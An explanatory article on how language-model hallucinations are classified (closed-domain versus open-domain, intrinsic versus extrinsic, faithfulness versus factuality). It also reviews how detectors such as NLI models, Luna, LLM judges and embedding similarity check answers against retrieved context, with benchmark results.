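# Closed-domain and open-domain hallucination: what checking an answer against its context can and cannot catch

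## Two kinds of hallucination and the systems in which they occur

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. After training on very large collections of text, it can answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Its answers read equally well whether they are right or wrong. Researchers call a plausible but unfounded statement in an answer a hallucination, though they disagree about what counts as unfounded.

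Language models produce two kinds of hallucination. When a model summarises an article and includes a detail that the article lacks, the error is a closed-domain hallucination. An open-domain hallucination is a false claim about the world, such as the wrong date for a battle. Many hallucination detectors compare an answer only with the text that the model received along with the question. That comparison can expose the added detail, but it will miss the wrong date if the text contains the same mistake, and it can't be made at all if the user supplied no text.

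### One question, from search to answer

Suppose someone asks a medical information service when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine. Many such services use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component, the retriever, fetches passages and a language model uses them to answer. Beforehand, the operator cuts a collection of documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The retriever converts the question in the same way and returns the passages with the nearest embeddings. *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023) searched 250,000 passages for a test on Covid-19 questions and paired each question with the best four.

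The fetched passages are the context. In this example, one of them is a news item that dates the FDA's approval of the vaccine to 2019, an example used in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The system combines the context and question into one prompt, usually with an instruction to rely on the passages. The language model answers that the FDA approved the vaccine in December 2019. Before the user sees this answer, a detector takes in the context and the answer and returns a score. If the score exceeds the operator's chosen threshold, the system can withhold the answer or attach a warning.

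The context contains the year but not the month. December is still correct, because the FDA approved the vaccine, Ervebo, on 19 December 2019. Unless it made a lucky guess, the model took the month from its parametric knowledge, which is what it stored in its weights during training. The design of RAG does not prevent this. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), the original RAG paper, presented RAG as a way to combine a model's parametric memory with a searchable memory that the operator can replace as the world changes.

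How much a model draws on parametric knowledge seems to depend on the instruction and on the model. In an experiment from *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model that was given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from the context declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages, which required a different instruction, the same model got 83.7% of its answers right. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's football team without context, but replied that it lacked the information when the retriever had fetched the wrong passages.

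Other systems are given a context but do not always answer from it. *MemGuard* (2026), a study of models that keep a long-term memory of their users, has a separate error class for answers that draw on the model's training instead of the retrieved text. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) found that, on scientific questions, some models frequently dropped a correct answer of their own in favour of a misleading passage, while others kept their answer when given irrelevant passages. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), fine-tuning a model on questions it can already answer makes it rely more on its earlier training, while fine-tuning it on passages that contradict that training makes it rely on that training less.

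### Where the two terms come from

The two terms come from a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI defines a closed-domain hallucination as a case where the model is told to use only the information in a given context but makes up extra information. An open-domain hallucination is a false claim about the world that the model states confidently when no supplied context is involved. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones.

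OpenAI also trained against the two kinds of hallucination in different ways. For closed-domain hallucinations, GPT-4 could generate the training data itself. It listed the hallucinations in an answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked the result, for up to five rounds. For open-domain hallucinations, the company collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and added further comparisons that people had labelled. GPT-4 needed only the prompt and the answer to look for unsupported additions, but identifying falsehoods required outside information.

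In October 2023 Friel and Sanyal, of the software company Galileo, adopted both terms in their paper on ChainPoll, a detector that asks a second model the same question about an answer several times. They defined open-domain hallucinations as false claims about the world and closed-domain hallucinations as departures from a specific reference text. These looser definitions omit OpenAI's condition about instructions and the condition that an open-domain error occurs without a context, so a single claim can be both kinds of hallucination. If the model in the Ebola example had answered "2021", its answer would have been false and would also have departed from its context.

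In these terms, "domain" means the source of evidence used to judge a claim. In research on question answering, the same word often means subject matter, so a closed-domain system handles one field, such as medicine, and an open-domain system handles anything. The two senses get mixed up. PC Gamer's *New ChatGPT bot is out, promises to hallucinate less* explained OpenAI's figures with a definition of closed-domain question answering and concluded that GPT-4 was still struggling with "the broader strokes". *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024), a study of false claims by language models, uses "open domain" as a subject heading beside biomedicine, finance, science and education. Friel and Sanyal's test data show that the distinction between the two kinds of hallucination doesn't depend on subject matter. The trivia questions in one of their sets originally came with documents to read. They removed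 the documents, kept the same topics, and used the set to test for open-domain hallucination.

Others have since adopted the two terms. *GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the closed-domain problem, where the context should be the model's only source, from an open-domain problem that concerns "all factual knowledge in the world". *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) likewise describes open-domain factual hallucinations as content that conflicts with world knowledge or cannot be verified from it. The more common terms for nearly the same division are faithfulness and factuality, which *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) helped to establish and *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) still uses. A claim is faithful if the context supports it and factually correct if it agrees with the facts at the time in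 question.

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) attaches a time index to the world knowledge against which a claim is checked. An example from *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* shows why this is needed. An answer gives the number of countries using the euro as 19, and the correction is 20. Twenty was right from 2023 until Bulgaria became the twenty-first in January 2026.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

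The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination can look equivalent to "closed-domain" and "open-domain" hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divided the hallucinations in machine-written summaries into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material in the source document, and extrinsic ones, which add material that a reader cannot infer from it. Ji and colleagues gave the definitions that became standard, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it.

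It is tempting to equate intrinsic with closed-domain and extrinsic with open-domain. That would be a mistake, and a little notation makes it plain. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write R ⊨ c when a reference text R gives sufficient evidence for a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when R contradicts c. Their R is a set of short reference answers, but a retrieved context can take its place:

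- c is an intrinsic hallucination if R ⊨ ¬c.
- c is an extrinsic hallucination if neither R ⊨ c nor R ⊨ ¬c.
- c is a closed-domain hallucination if R ⊨ c fails, which covers both cases above.
- c is an open-domain hallucination if c is false. R does not appear in the condition.

Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination are therefore both types of closed-domain hallucination, and whether an answer is true is a separate question. The table below lists possible answers to the Ebola question. The context gives the year 2019 in every row except the last, where it contains a misprint.

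| Answer | Relation to the context | Older label | Closed-domain hallucination | Open-domain hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | supported | none | no | no |
| 2021 | contradicted | intrinsic | yes | yes |
| December 2019 | neither | extrinsic | yes | no |
| March 2019 | neither | extrinsic | yes | yes |
| 2018, copied from a misprint | supported | none | no | yes |

Ji and colleagues pointed out that an extrinsic hallucination may be true, although more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong in the summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined in 2020. Even an intrinsic hallucination can be true if the context is wrong. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a context that dates Google's founding to 2001 and an answer with the correct year, 1998.

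### A rival meaning of "open-domain"

Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, use "closed-domain" much as Friel and Sanyal do, but they define an open-domain hallucination as a statement with no grounding in the model's parametric knowledge or training data, whether or not it is factually accurate. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define "extrinsic" in nearly the same way. In one of their examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the Paris Games of 2024 the answer is wrong, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) combines both senses of "extrinsic" in a single definition.

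There is a reasonable argument for this usage. Judging truth requires an outside authority, which Bang and colleagues note can be hard to define and sometimes controversial, whereas the training data and the input are fixed bodies of text. The definition also isolates a particular defect, the model's failure to recognise what it has not learned. But hardly anyone can apply it directly, because developers often keep their training data private. Ridder and Schilling acknowledge this problem and worked around it by writing questions from Wikipedia material newer than 22 February 2024, which the models they tested could not have seen.

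The Tokyo reply is misleading to someone deciding whether to believe it, wherever it came from. So from here on, an open-domain hallucination is a false claim about the world, regardless of the context or the training data. A closed-domain hallucination is a claim that the context contradicts or does not support. In both definitions, a claim is a statement that can be true or false and that a reader can check on its own.

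An answer of "I don't know" makes no claim about the subject of the question, so it counts as neither kind of hallucination. Many researchers have used looser definitions. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The choice of definition can considerably change how good a model appears. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered short factual questions with almost the same accuracy, 24% and 22%. But o4-mini was wrong 75% of the time and almost never abstained, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong 26% of the time and abstained on 52% of the questions.

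### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each answer a score, which is higher the more the answer looks like a hallucination. For example, a detector might score ten answers, four of which contain a hallucination. It gives those four 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the other six 0.7, 0.55, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The operator flags every answer that scores above 0.5, five in total.

Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination, here three of five, or 60%. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, here three of four, or 75%. The two sound answers above the threshold are false alarms, and the false-alarm rate is their share of all sound answers, two of six, or 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would raise recall to 100% but add a third false alarm.

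AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the detector ranks hallucinated answers above sound ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Four hallucinated and six sound answers make 24 pairs, and the hallucinated answer has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

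A detector with a good AUROC can still have poor precision when hallucinations are rare. If only four answers in a hundred contain a hallucination, a detector with the same 75% recall and 33% false-alarm rate flags three of those four along with 32 sound answers, and its precision falls to about 9%.

All of these figures also depend on who labelled the answers as hallucinated and by what rule. Flagging "December 2019" is a success under closed-domain labels but a false alarm under open-domain ones. Valjakka and colleagues measured the effect on 900 answers that a human annotator had labelled for factual correctness. When automatic labelling required support from the short reference answers, most of its errors were correct answers marked as hallucinated. When the researchers instead instructed the labelling models to judge correctness, agreement with the human labels improved for most combinations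 of labelling and answering model.

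## When support from the context and truth come apart

Belikova and Rykov's notation distinguishes faithfulness from factual correctness. For an input x, C(x) is the source supplied with it, such as an article to summarise, R(x) is the material that the retriever returned, and W_t is a reference for what is true of the world at time t. Each can support a claim, contradict it or leave it undetermined. Faithfulness is the claim's relation to C(x) or R(x), and factual correctness is its relation to W_t.

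No one has a complete W_t to consult. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, suggest using a fixed version of a limited reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. They accept that a checker then measures agreement with that reference, not absolute truth. A claim can be true even if the reference neither confirms nor contradicts it.

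### The four combinations

Microsoft's groundedness detection service compares a model's answer with source material and can rewrite the parts that disagree. In one example from its documentation, the answer dates the Battle of Hastings to 1065 and the source gives the correct year, 1066. The service flags 1065 and replaces it with 1066. Only this example comes from Microsoft. The other five rows of the table are variants constructed by changing the date in the source, the answer or both.

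| Date in the source | Date in the answer | What the source does to the claim | Faithful | Factually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1066 | 1066 | supports it | yes | yes |
| 1066 | 1065 (Microsoft's example) | contradicts it | no | no |
| 1065 | 1065 | supports it | yes | no |
| 1065 | 1066 | contradicts it | no | yes |
| none | 1066 | leaves it undetermined | no | yes |
| none | 1065 | leaves it undetermined | no | no |

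When the source gives the correct date, the faithful answer is also the true one, so it is easy to confuse faithfulness with factual correctness. Microsoft's documentation confuses them when it recommends the service for verifying the accuracy of medical answers. When the source gives the wrong date, the faithful answer is the false one, and a service that edits answers to match their source would change the correct 1066 to 1065. When the source gives no date, neither answer is faithful, so checking faithfulness can't distinguish the true answer from the false one.

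An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, so someone has to find out whether the answer or the source is wrong. The source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic hallucination, which has to be checked against other evidence. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore treats "refuted" and "ungrounded" as separate outcomes.

### Harder contexts

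The Hastings example is easy because the date will never change, the battle really happened and a single sentence answers the question. Many contexts lack one or more of these features.

In another of Microsoft's examples, the question is "What is the current interest rate?" and the source puts the rate at 4.5% as of July 2024. When the model answers 5%, the service replaces the answer with "The interest rate is 4.5%." If the source was accurate in July 2024, its statement remains accurate because it is dated. The replacement omits the date, so it is true at some times and false at others, and the source doesn't support it for any later day. An undated source would be a worse problem, because an answer that repeated it years later would be faithful to the source but might well be false.

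With fiction, an answer can contradict its context and still be true of the world. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Adding "in the stories" to the passage's claim removes much of the conflict. "In the stories, Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" is faithful to the passage and also factually correct, because it describes Arthur Conan Doyle's books. Hypotheticals work the same way. Someone who asks whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled wants a conditional claim, which can be true even though gravity has not doubled.

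If the answer lacks such a phrase, somebody must decide which reading counts. Liu and colleagues call this a conflict policy, a rule for which source takes priority when sources conflict. The reply about Holmes is a hallucination if the passage takes priority, but not if the real world does. They want benchmark designers to state their policy, and they concede that the choice can be subjective.

Some documents make their contents true. For example, a shop's returns policy might set the return period at 30 days. An answer that the policy supports is then also factually correct, provided that this version is in force. Few documents do this for everything they contain. In one Microsoft example, an internal document lists SuperWidget v2.2 as a company's latest product. The company may choose its own version numbers, but the statement becomes false when it releases v2.3. In Microsoft's medical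 example, the source gives a patient's name as Jane, but a medical record only reports a name, and a clerk can enter the wrong one.

Retrieved passages can also contradict each other. Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, counted a sentence as grounded if at least one document supported it. Under that rule, if one passage dates the Battle of Hastings to 1065 and another to 1066, both dates are grounded, though they cannot both be true. Under strict logic, the two passages together would support every claim, because contradictory premises entail anything. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* is more informative because it collects one set of supporting passages and another of refuting passages for each claim. A person can then see the conflict, and the system may abstain. It seems best to treat R(x) as a whole as leaving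 the date undetermined. An answer that reports the disagreement and gives both dates would still be faithful.

### Inferences that need background knowledge

A sports article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986. A summary of the article states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. That is correct, and a golf fan would say that the article supports it, but a reader can infer it only by knowing that the Masters winner receives a green jacket.

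*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a class called Out-Dependent. A sentence is Out-Dependent if the document alone does not entail it, but the document and outside knowledge together do. Formally, D ⊭ s but D ∪ E ⊨ s, where s is the sentence, D is the document, and E is external knowledge about the world, excluding knowledge of the language itself.

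The definition is precise, but it covers more than inferences. If E entails s on its own, then D ∪ E entails s too. The answer "1066" is therefore Out-Dependent when the source gives no date, even though the source contributes nothing to it. In the golf example, by contrast, the document supplies the number of jackets and outside knowledge supplies only their meaning. A reader deciding how far to trust the source would want to distinguish these cases.

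Two graduate students built a benchmark called VeriGray by applying the scheme to 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries. About 9% of the sentences were Out-Dependent, 74% were faithful and 15% were unfaithful. These rates are not typical. The documents come from *FaithBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark for summaries. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), FaithBench's articles were selected because detectors often disagreed about their summaries.

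### How often unsupported claims are true

The earliest large counts of unsupported but true summaries come from summarisation systems that are now obsolete. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues had people judge one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Depending on the system, between 2.6% and 7.8% of the summaries contained unsupported material but were true, in the opinion of all three annotators. Annotators also found unsupported material, mostly additions, in 76.9% of the journalists' own summaries. The researchers presumed that these summaries were true and did not check them.

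A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a much larger share of true additions. They examined 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries that a model called BART generated from BBC articles. The article supported 67.7% of the items. Another 15.5% were absent from it but true, and 14.8% were absent and counted as false. One article about the migrant crisis mentions only "Mr Juncker", while its summary correctly has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

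About half of the additions in Cao and colleagues' data were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Part of the gap must arise because Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries rather than individual additions, so a true addition did not count if the same summary also contained a mistake. The studies also used different models. Cao and colleagues counted an item as false if they could find nothing online to confirm or refute it, which would have narrowed the gap.

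Stolfo's 2024 experiments tested long answers written with retrieved documents, rather than summaries. For Falcon 180B, the largest model tested, about 25% of the outputs that contained a correct answer had no support in the retrieved documents or in a searched collection of training text. The test for a correct answer only looked for the right string of characters, and Stolfo found many unsupported sentences that placed a correct name in a false or nonsensical statement, so the 25% figure does not measure how often claims were true but unsupported.

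### A benchmark that asks both questions

Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built a benchmark called FHSumBench to test whether language models can judge faithfulness and factual correctness separately. They started with correct summaries from two older datasets, one of them Cao and colleagues'. To make an addition, software picked out the named people, places and organisations in a summary and attached to one of them either its correct description from Wikidata, a public database, or a description of something else. For example, a summary that mentions Belfast gains either "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true, or "a city in America", which is false. The benchmark has 501 summaries with true additions, 410 with false additions and 425 with none.

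The judge models gave each summary one label for faithfulness and another for factual correctness. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, put summaries in the right category.

| How GPT-4o judged | True addition | False addition | No addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, from the article and summary | 41% | 95% | 51% |
| With three worked examples | 47% | 89% | 48% |
| After reasoning step by step | 22% | 94% | 73% |
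| With evidence from the article and a knowledge base | 48% | 83% | 48% |
| With a second search for missing evidence | 44% | 83% | 65% |

GPT-4o detected false additions easily because they matched neither the article nor its own knowledge, but it had far more trouble with true additions. Qi and colleagues inspected 30 of its errors on true additions when it reasoned step by step. In 19 of them, it labeled the summary free of hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it treated the addition as coming from the article. For example, one summary called Scotland a "home nation of the United Kingdom", a description that was not in the article. GPT-4o's reasoning described the phrase as factual but irrelevant, yet it judged the summary faithful. When the researchers supplied retrieved evidence, GPT-4o corrected 9 or 11 of the 19 errors, depending on the search method.

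A judge's knowledge can therefore interfere with a faithfulness check, and larger models are not always better at these checks. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter model recognised 41% of true additions when judging directly, while the 72-billion-parameter model recognised 18%. The problem persisted in models released after 2024. On VeriGray, Ding and colleagues found that judges including GPT-5 missed most Out-Dependent sentences, usually by labelling them faithful. They suspect that the judges were implicitly using outside knowledge.

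Specialised tools did no better on FHSumBench. Cao and colleagues built a detector that compares a name's probability with and without the source article. It judged factual correctness with 91% accuracy on their own data, but on FHSumBench it scored almost the same as random guessing.

The retrieval results depend on a makeshift W_t. Wikidata matched only 35.9% of the named items in the summaries, so Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write encyclopedia-style descriptions to serve as evidence. They checked 50 of these and found 94% accurate. One fault they describe is that GPT-4o, writing for an article from 2016, described Donald Trump as the 45th US president, in office from 2017 to 2021. That was correct when GPT-4o wrote it but not at the time of the article, so a checker using it would have applied the wrong t.

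FHSumBench also omits one of the four combinations, summaries that are both faithful and false, because Qi and colleagues assume that the news articles are accurate. VeriGray similarly assumes that the document and external knowledge do not contradict each other. Neither benchmark can therefore show how a judge handles a case like the misdated Hastings source.

### Whether a true but unsupported claim is an error

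Suppose a user asks who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, and the retriever returns a biography of Shakespeare that mentions only *Hamlet*. The model answers correctly. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) still classes this as a failure, because the user can't verify the answer from the documents provided, and because a model that falls back on parametric knowledge will be wrong whenever that knowledge is wrong. The paper proposes running the question with and without retrieval, and treating identical answers as a sign that the model may have ignored its context. This test is weak, because the answers would also be identical if the model had used a passage that supported the answer it would have given anyway.

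The case for strictness is strongest when the reader needs the source as much as the fact. A lawyer who wants to rely on a rule in court has to cite an authority for it, so an answer that states the rule correctly but cites no authority leaves the lawyer with most of the work still to do. In medicine, a reader can attribute an unsupported detail to the wrong source. Suppose a patient's record lists a blood thinner but gives no reason for it, and a summary adds that the patient takes it for an irregular heartbeat. Even if the guess is right, the next doctor will read it as something a colleague examined and wrote down.

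But background knowledge often makes a text more useful. Cao and colleagues argue that including Juncker's title helps readers who don't know who he is. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are true and improve a summary, and they point out that a good sports report draws on an understanding of the game. By their figures, a rule against all unsupported material would have rejected about three quarters of the journalists' summaries that the BBC published. Even in medicine, a strict rule would stop an assistant from explaining a technical term unless the record defined it.

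As a compromise, *FaithBench* labels a hallucination "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. Ding and colleagues object that annotators can't apply this label consistently, because readers differ in what they know and welcome. Their own category doesn't depend on what readers welcome, but it only identifies which claims need outside knowledge, so someone still has to decide whether to allow those claims.

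This dispute depends partly on how reliable models are. When nine in ten of the claims a model added to its context were wrong, flagging all of them removed many errors and little of value. If most added claims are true, the same rule mainly removes correct information. More reliable models therefore weaken the case for flagging every addition as a likely error, but a lawyer who needs a citation still needs a source for each addition, even a true one.

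If the operator has told the model to use only the context, as in OpenAI's original definition, the Shakespeare answer breaks a rule that the user may be relying on. Without that instruction, it is a correct answer. The model could also say that the documents do not name the play's author and that it is answering from general knowledge. The context still wouldn't support the claim, but the user would know to check it elsewhere.

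## How detectors check an answer against its context

Anyone who builds a context-only detector has to decide how it should treat claims that the context neither supports nor contradicts. Many of these detectors build on natural language inference (NLI), an older language-processing task that gives such claims their own label.

### Natural language inference

An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how likely the premise is to entail the hypothesis, contradict it or do neither. In examples from a Stanford lecture, "the turtle moved" entails "one animal moved" and contradicts "no animal moved". "The turtle was hungry" would be neutral, because it could be true or false given the premise. To check an answer, a detector uses the context as the premise and the answer, or a piece of it, as the hypothesis.

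The detector then has to turn three probabilities into one score. In an example from *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an answer says that a free trial includes priority email support, but the context describes the trial without mentioning support. Suppose an NLI model assigns this claim probabilities of 0.05 for entailment, 0.10 for contradiction and 0.85 for neutral. A detector that reports one minus the probability of entailment gives the claim a score of 0.95 and flags it. A detector that reports the probability of contradiction gives it 0.10 and lets it pass. The first detector looks for every closed-domain hallucination, while the second looks only for intrinsic ones. Yu and colleagues' own detector follows the stricter rule and flags any claim that the context does not entail, even a true one.

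The strict rule needs an exception for sentences that make no claim. "Here is what I found" is neutral with respect to any context, but it isn't a hallucination. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that marks this sentence as not requiring a check.

### Luna, step by step

Galileo, the company behind ChainPoll, wanted a detector that was fast and cheap enough to check every answer before a user saw it. *Luna* (Belyi, Friel and colleagues, 2024) describes the result, an encoder with 440 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot has. An encoder reads text and outputs numbers about it instead of writing more text. The researchers started with an encoder already trained for NLI and trained it further on RAG answers from five fields, including customer support, finance and law. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku wrote the answers, and GPT-4-turbo labelled which sentences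 the context supported. If the context supported only part of a sentence, the whole sentence counted as unsupported.

Luna works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and reads 512 of them at a time. Retrieved contexts are often longer than that, so it proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the context into windows. Each window contains the whole question, the whole answer and as much of the context as fits. A 20-token question and a 92-token answer leave room for 400 tokens of context, so a 2,000-token context needs five windows.
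2. For each answer token j and window i, it estimates a support probability p_j^i, the probability that the text in that window entails the token.
3. It keeps each token's highest probability over all the windows, p_j = max_i p_j^i. Support in one window is enough.
4. It takes the lowest of these values over all the tokens, P_S = min_j p_j. The answer is only as well supported as its least supported token.
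5. The hallucination score is P_H = 1 − P_S.

Luna uses only the probability of entailment, so neutral and contradicted tokens both get low support. The operator can see which words lack support but not whether the context contradicts them.

Suppose the context for the Ebola question fills two windows. The first contains the vaccine's name, Ervebo, the second contains its approval year, 2019, and neither contains the month. The answer is "Ervebo, December 2019", which we treat as three tokens. The probabilities below are invented.

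| Token | Window 1 | Window 2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ervebo | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| December | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2019 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The minimum of the last column is 0.12, so the hallucination score is 0.88 and Luna would flag the answer because of "December". The month is correct, but Belyi and colleagues intend Luna only for closed-domain hallucinations.

The order of the steps matters. Without "December", the context would fully support the answer, and Luna would give it a hallucination score of 1 − 0.94 = 0.06. A detector that first scored each window as a whole would get a minimum of 0.10 for the first window and 0.20 for the second. Because neither window supports the whole answer, even the better one would give a hallucination score of 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, a false alarm.

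Taking the maximum for each token separately can, however, make an unsupported claim look supported. Suppose an answer says that the FDA approved Ervebo in 2019. If one window says that Ervebo is a vaccine and another says that the FDA approved some other drug in 2019, "Ervebo" and "2019" might both receive high support although nothing connects them. Conversely, if a claim follows only from two sentences taken together and they fall in different windows, neither window supports it.

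### Luna's results

Belyi and colleagues tested Luna on RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 model answers that people had checked against their source texts. RAGTruth's test data contain 900 answers for each of three tasks, according to *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026): answering questions, summarising news and turning structured business data into prose. The annotators marked conflicts with the source and baseless additions, and classed each as evident or subtle.

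Luna's precision on RAGTruth was 52.7% and its recall was 86.1%. Researchers often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. Luna's F1 was 65.4%, slightly better than the 63.4% for GPT-4-turbo with a simple prompt. A 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 reached 78.7%, but unlike Luna, it had been trained on RAGTruth.

On Galileo's own test set, Luna's AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.74 for ChainPoll running on GPT-3.5. GPT-4-turbo labeled both this set and the training data, so 0.80 measures how well Luna reproduced GPT-4-turbo's judgments. Luna also did better on subjects covered in its training. On financial questions, which often require reading tables, the full version scored 0.82, while a version trained without financial examples scored 0.64.

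Luna did worse on long contexts. On legal contracts, its performance was 12.55% lower for contexts of 5,000 to 16,000 tokens than for those under 5,000, and 31.98% lower for contexts over 16,000, though this last group had only 78 examples. One possible cause is the maximum in step 3, since every additional window gives an unsupported token another chance to receive a high probability by mistake. The GPT-3.5 detectors failed completely on the longest group because the text exceeded that model's input limit. Many later models accept far more text, so Luna no longer has this advantage over them.

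### Judges that read the context

The main alternative to an encoder is a judge, a general language model prompted to judge whether an answer is faithful to its context. Sinha (2025) used a very simple judge in *The Semantic Illusion*, giving GPT-4o-mini a document and a response and telling it to reply with one word, "faithful" or "hallucination".

The wording of a judge's prompt can matter a lot. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), replacing a generic question with one aimed at faithfulness raised a judge's AUROC on RAGTruth from 0.788 to 0.880. A judge may also draw on its own knowledge when it should use only the context, as GPT-4o did on FHSumBench.

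RT4CHART uses a judge in several stages. A language model first splits the answer into claims without seeing the context, so that the context can't influence how it words them. The judge then compares each claim with overlapping chunks of the context, normally 25 sentences long, and labels it "entailed", "contradicted" or "not in context". If any chunk contradicts the claim, the provisional label is "contradicted". Otherwise, if at least one chunk supports the claim, the label is "entailed". Luna instead takes the maximum across windows, so a window that supports a token outweighs any window that contradicts it.

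The judge then checks each claim again against the whole context. In the free-trial example, the answer says that verified new users can get a single seven-day extension. That follows from three sentences in the context. One limits the extension to the free trial, another limits eligibility to new users who have verified their identity, and a third gives the length. No chunk contains all three, so the judge first labels the claim "not in context". The second check, which Luna lacks, corrects the label to "entailed".

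This costs more than one pass through a small encoder, but Yu and colleagues paid only about one cent per answer using GPT-4o mini.

### Small encoders against large models

Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) argue for using a small model as the checker in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*. RoBERTa-large, an encoder with 355 million parameters, reached 90.2% accuracy on a set of questions about Wikipedia passages after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 91.1%, and GPT-4o reached 95.5% with only a prompt. The researchers estimate that RoBERTa-large needed about a fifteenth of the computation that the Llama model did.

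But their task was to decide whether the context contained enough information to answer a question, before any model had answered it. Deciding whether a finished answer is faithful seems to be harder for small encoders. In *SIRIN*, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) tested the same types of detector on both tasks. A fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder and a prompted GPT-5.4-mini both had an AUROC of 0.913 when deciding whether a question was answerable. The encoder scored 0.777 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.846 when finding hallucinations in answers to questions from the same dataset.

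The gap was larger on parts of RAGTruth. The table gives AUROC for each task.

| Detector | Answering questions | Summarising news | Prose from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned encoder | 0.802 | 0.622 | 0.796 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned encoder | 0.816 | 0.630 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |

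On summaries, both encoders scored closer to chance than to GPT-5.4-mini. The best detector was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, but only after fine-tuning. With a prompt alone, it was no better overall than ModernBERT. So an operator with enough labelled examples can fine-tune a model that fits on a single graphics card and get better results than from a larger commercial model. Without those examples, prompting the larger model is probably the better choice.

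### Embedding similarity

A method that takes even less computation reuses a retriever's embeddings. Sinha scored an answer r against the retrieved documents d as 1 − max_d cos(φ(r), φ(d)), where φ(r) and φ(d) are the embeddings of the answer and a document, and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. An answer that resembles none of the documents gets a high score.

Sinha combined this score with an NLI score and a measure of word similarity. He set the threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinations and then counted how many sound answers the detector also flagged:

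| Test data | Source of the hallucinations | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers swapped in from other questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | biographies by GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | answers by six models | 88% |
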